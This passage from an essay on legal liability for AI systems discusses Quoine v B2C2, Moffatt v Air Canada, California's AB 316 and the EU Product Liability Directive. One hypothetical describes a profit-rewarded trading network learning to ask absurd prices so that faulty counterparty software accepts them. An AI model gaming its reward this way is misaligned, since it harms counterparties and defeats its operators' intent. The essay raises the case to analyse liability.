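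A later article, *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, repeats the confusion by treating deterministic algorithms as ones that merely apply pre-programmed rules, which puts a fixed trained network in the same category as Boonen's program. The trial judge was more careful. He decided only the case in front of him and expected the law to develop further for computers that might be said to have minds of their own.

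The majority's test would handle some cases badly. Suppose a trading company trains a network with rewards for profit, and the network learns to ask absurd prices whenever offers run out, because other people's faulty software sometimes accepts them. The engineers never thought of this. Under the majority's test, the company could probably keep the profit from the first such trade, since no programmer knew of the mistake or meant to exploit it. Its claim to profits from later trades would be weaker if its staff had noticed the pattern and left the network running.

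One appeal judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed with the result, writing that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances could have thought the trades were anything but the result of a serious error. Boonen's own email the next morning had the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance's test would work equally well for trained networks, because it doesn't depend on what anyone knew when writing the program. The majority objected that both sides had agreed to trade by computer without a final check, and that courts shouldn't add one afterwards. That concern about certainty in business is reasonable, but it applies whether or not the programs were hand-written.

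### An airline and its chatbot

In 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him he could apply for the reduction after buying his ticket. This was wrong, and the airline refused the refund. He took the case to the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, which handles small claims, and won in February 2024. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that he received $650.88 in damages.

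Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal, as quoted by the law firm Lerners, said this amounted to suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It called this argument "a remarkable submission". The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and held the airline responsible for the information on the site, whether it came from an ordinary page or the chatbot.

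According to Lerners, Moffatt had to establish that the airline owed him a duty of care, that the information it gave him was wrong or misleading, that the airline was negligent in giving it, that he relied on it, and that he lost money as a result. He did not have to show how the chatbot had arrived at its answer. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate.

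The decision is a modest precedent. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes it as a small step beyond earlier law, which had dealt with people's liability for "pre-programmed automated tools". The case also concerned an airline's information about its own fares. Someone injured after a general chatbot recommended mixing bleach with ammonia might face harder questions, such as whether the company owed every user a duty of care and whether an on-screen warning was enough.

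### California's ban on one defence

California has banned a defence that resembles Air Canada's. Since 1 January 2026, a law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* defines artificial intelligence to cover systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs affecting "physical or virtual environments", so the law should apply to both driving networks and chatbots.

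Under AB 316, defendants may still present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and other people's fault, so companies aren't liable for everything their systems do. According to the California Legislature's analysis of *AB 316* (2025), amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified how the bill affects other defences and evidence. The analysis also cites the existing rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. In an ordinary negligence case, the motorcyclist would therefore still have to show that the company was careless and that this caused her injury.

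The reference to foreseeability leaves room for much of Matthias's argument. A company can't defend itself by saying that the car acted by itself, but it can say that no careful developer would have foreseen this turn. That claim can be checked against evidence. The defence would be weak if the company's tests had already shown early turns, or if other companies had reported them. The claim that the car acted autonomously, by contrast, would be equally true whether the testing was careful or careless. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) calls the law a "simple but powerful guardrail". The law is simple, but how powerful it is will depend on how courts treat arguments about foresight.

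### The European Union's presumptions

The European Union has gone further by changing what injured people have to prove. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products first sold or put into use after 9 December 2026, and explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for defective products even if they were not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts deciding this have to consider the effects of the product's ability to keep learning after release.

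An injured person normally has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. For a trained network, the last two could be very difficult, so the Directive provides several kinds of help:

- If the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
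- The court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such damage.
- If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. The recitals, which explain the Directive's purpose, mention machine learning as a source of complexity and say that claimants don't have to explain an AI system's specific characteristics to show that proof would be too difficult.

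Suppose the motorcyclist's accident happened in Berlin in 2028 and involved a taxi that first went into service that year. She could ask for the sensor recordings and the software's logs. If they showed that she was clearly visible and had the right of way, she could argue that the turn was an obvious malfunction. If the recordings were less clear, she might present an expert who found that the same version had turned early in other cities. This evidence could make a defect likely, even if nobody could say which recorded drives or which part of the network produced the turn.

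Unless a member state has excluded this defence, manufacturers can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A company would have to show that the best available tests would have missed the problem. Showing that its network was too complicated to understand would not be enough, because discovering a defect is much easier than explaining it. Engineers can find out in a simulator that a car turns in front of motorbikes, for example, without knowing why.

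The Directive may help less with chatbots. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not a purely financial loss like Moffatt's. Someone injured by following a chatbot's bad advice might also have to show that the advice made the software defective. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2021, under the previous directive, that printing incorrect health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A court might treat a chatbot's advice the same way, or it might decide that producing safe answers is part of what the software is for.

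### What a claimant has to trace

The four rules differ in which of the three tracing questions an injured or disappointed person has to answer. In Quoine's case this was the defendant, since Quoine relied on the mistake:

| Rule | Which design choice? | Which training data? | Which internal mechanism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Quoine v B2C2*, majority | Yes: the fallback price, and what the programmer knew when writing it | Did not arise | Readable from the code |
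| *Moffatt v Air Canada* | No particular choice; a general lack of care was enough | No | No |
| AB 316, in a negligence case | Usually, to show what the company did carelessly | Rarely | Rarely, unless the company disputes the cause |
| EU Directive, if proof is too difficult | No, if a defect and causal link are likely | No | No |

Under AB 316, claimants need not answer the objection that the machine acted alone, but the law does not itself excuse them from any of the three questions. They can often prove carelessness by pointing to a decision, such as releasing a version without testing how it responds to motorbikes. They may still need help proving causation, because the company can argue that more testing would not have prevented this particular turn. Replaying the scene with a corrected version would be good evidence, but the claimant would need the software or a court order.

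Under the EU Directive, a manufacturer that wants to rebut a presumption may have to do some of this tracing itself. It could show that the network registered the motorbike and that a broken brake part from another company's repair caused the collision. It could also replay the scene with the motorbike in other positions and show that the car always waited when it had enough time. The manufacturer can do this much more easily than the motorcyclist, because it has the parameters, the recordings and the engineers. Her claim does not fail just because the manufacturer can't find out why its car turned.
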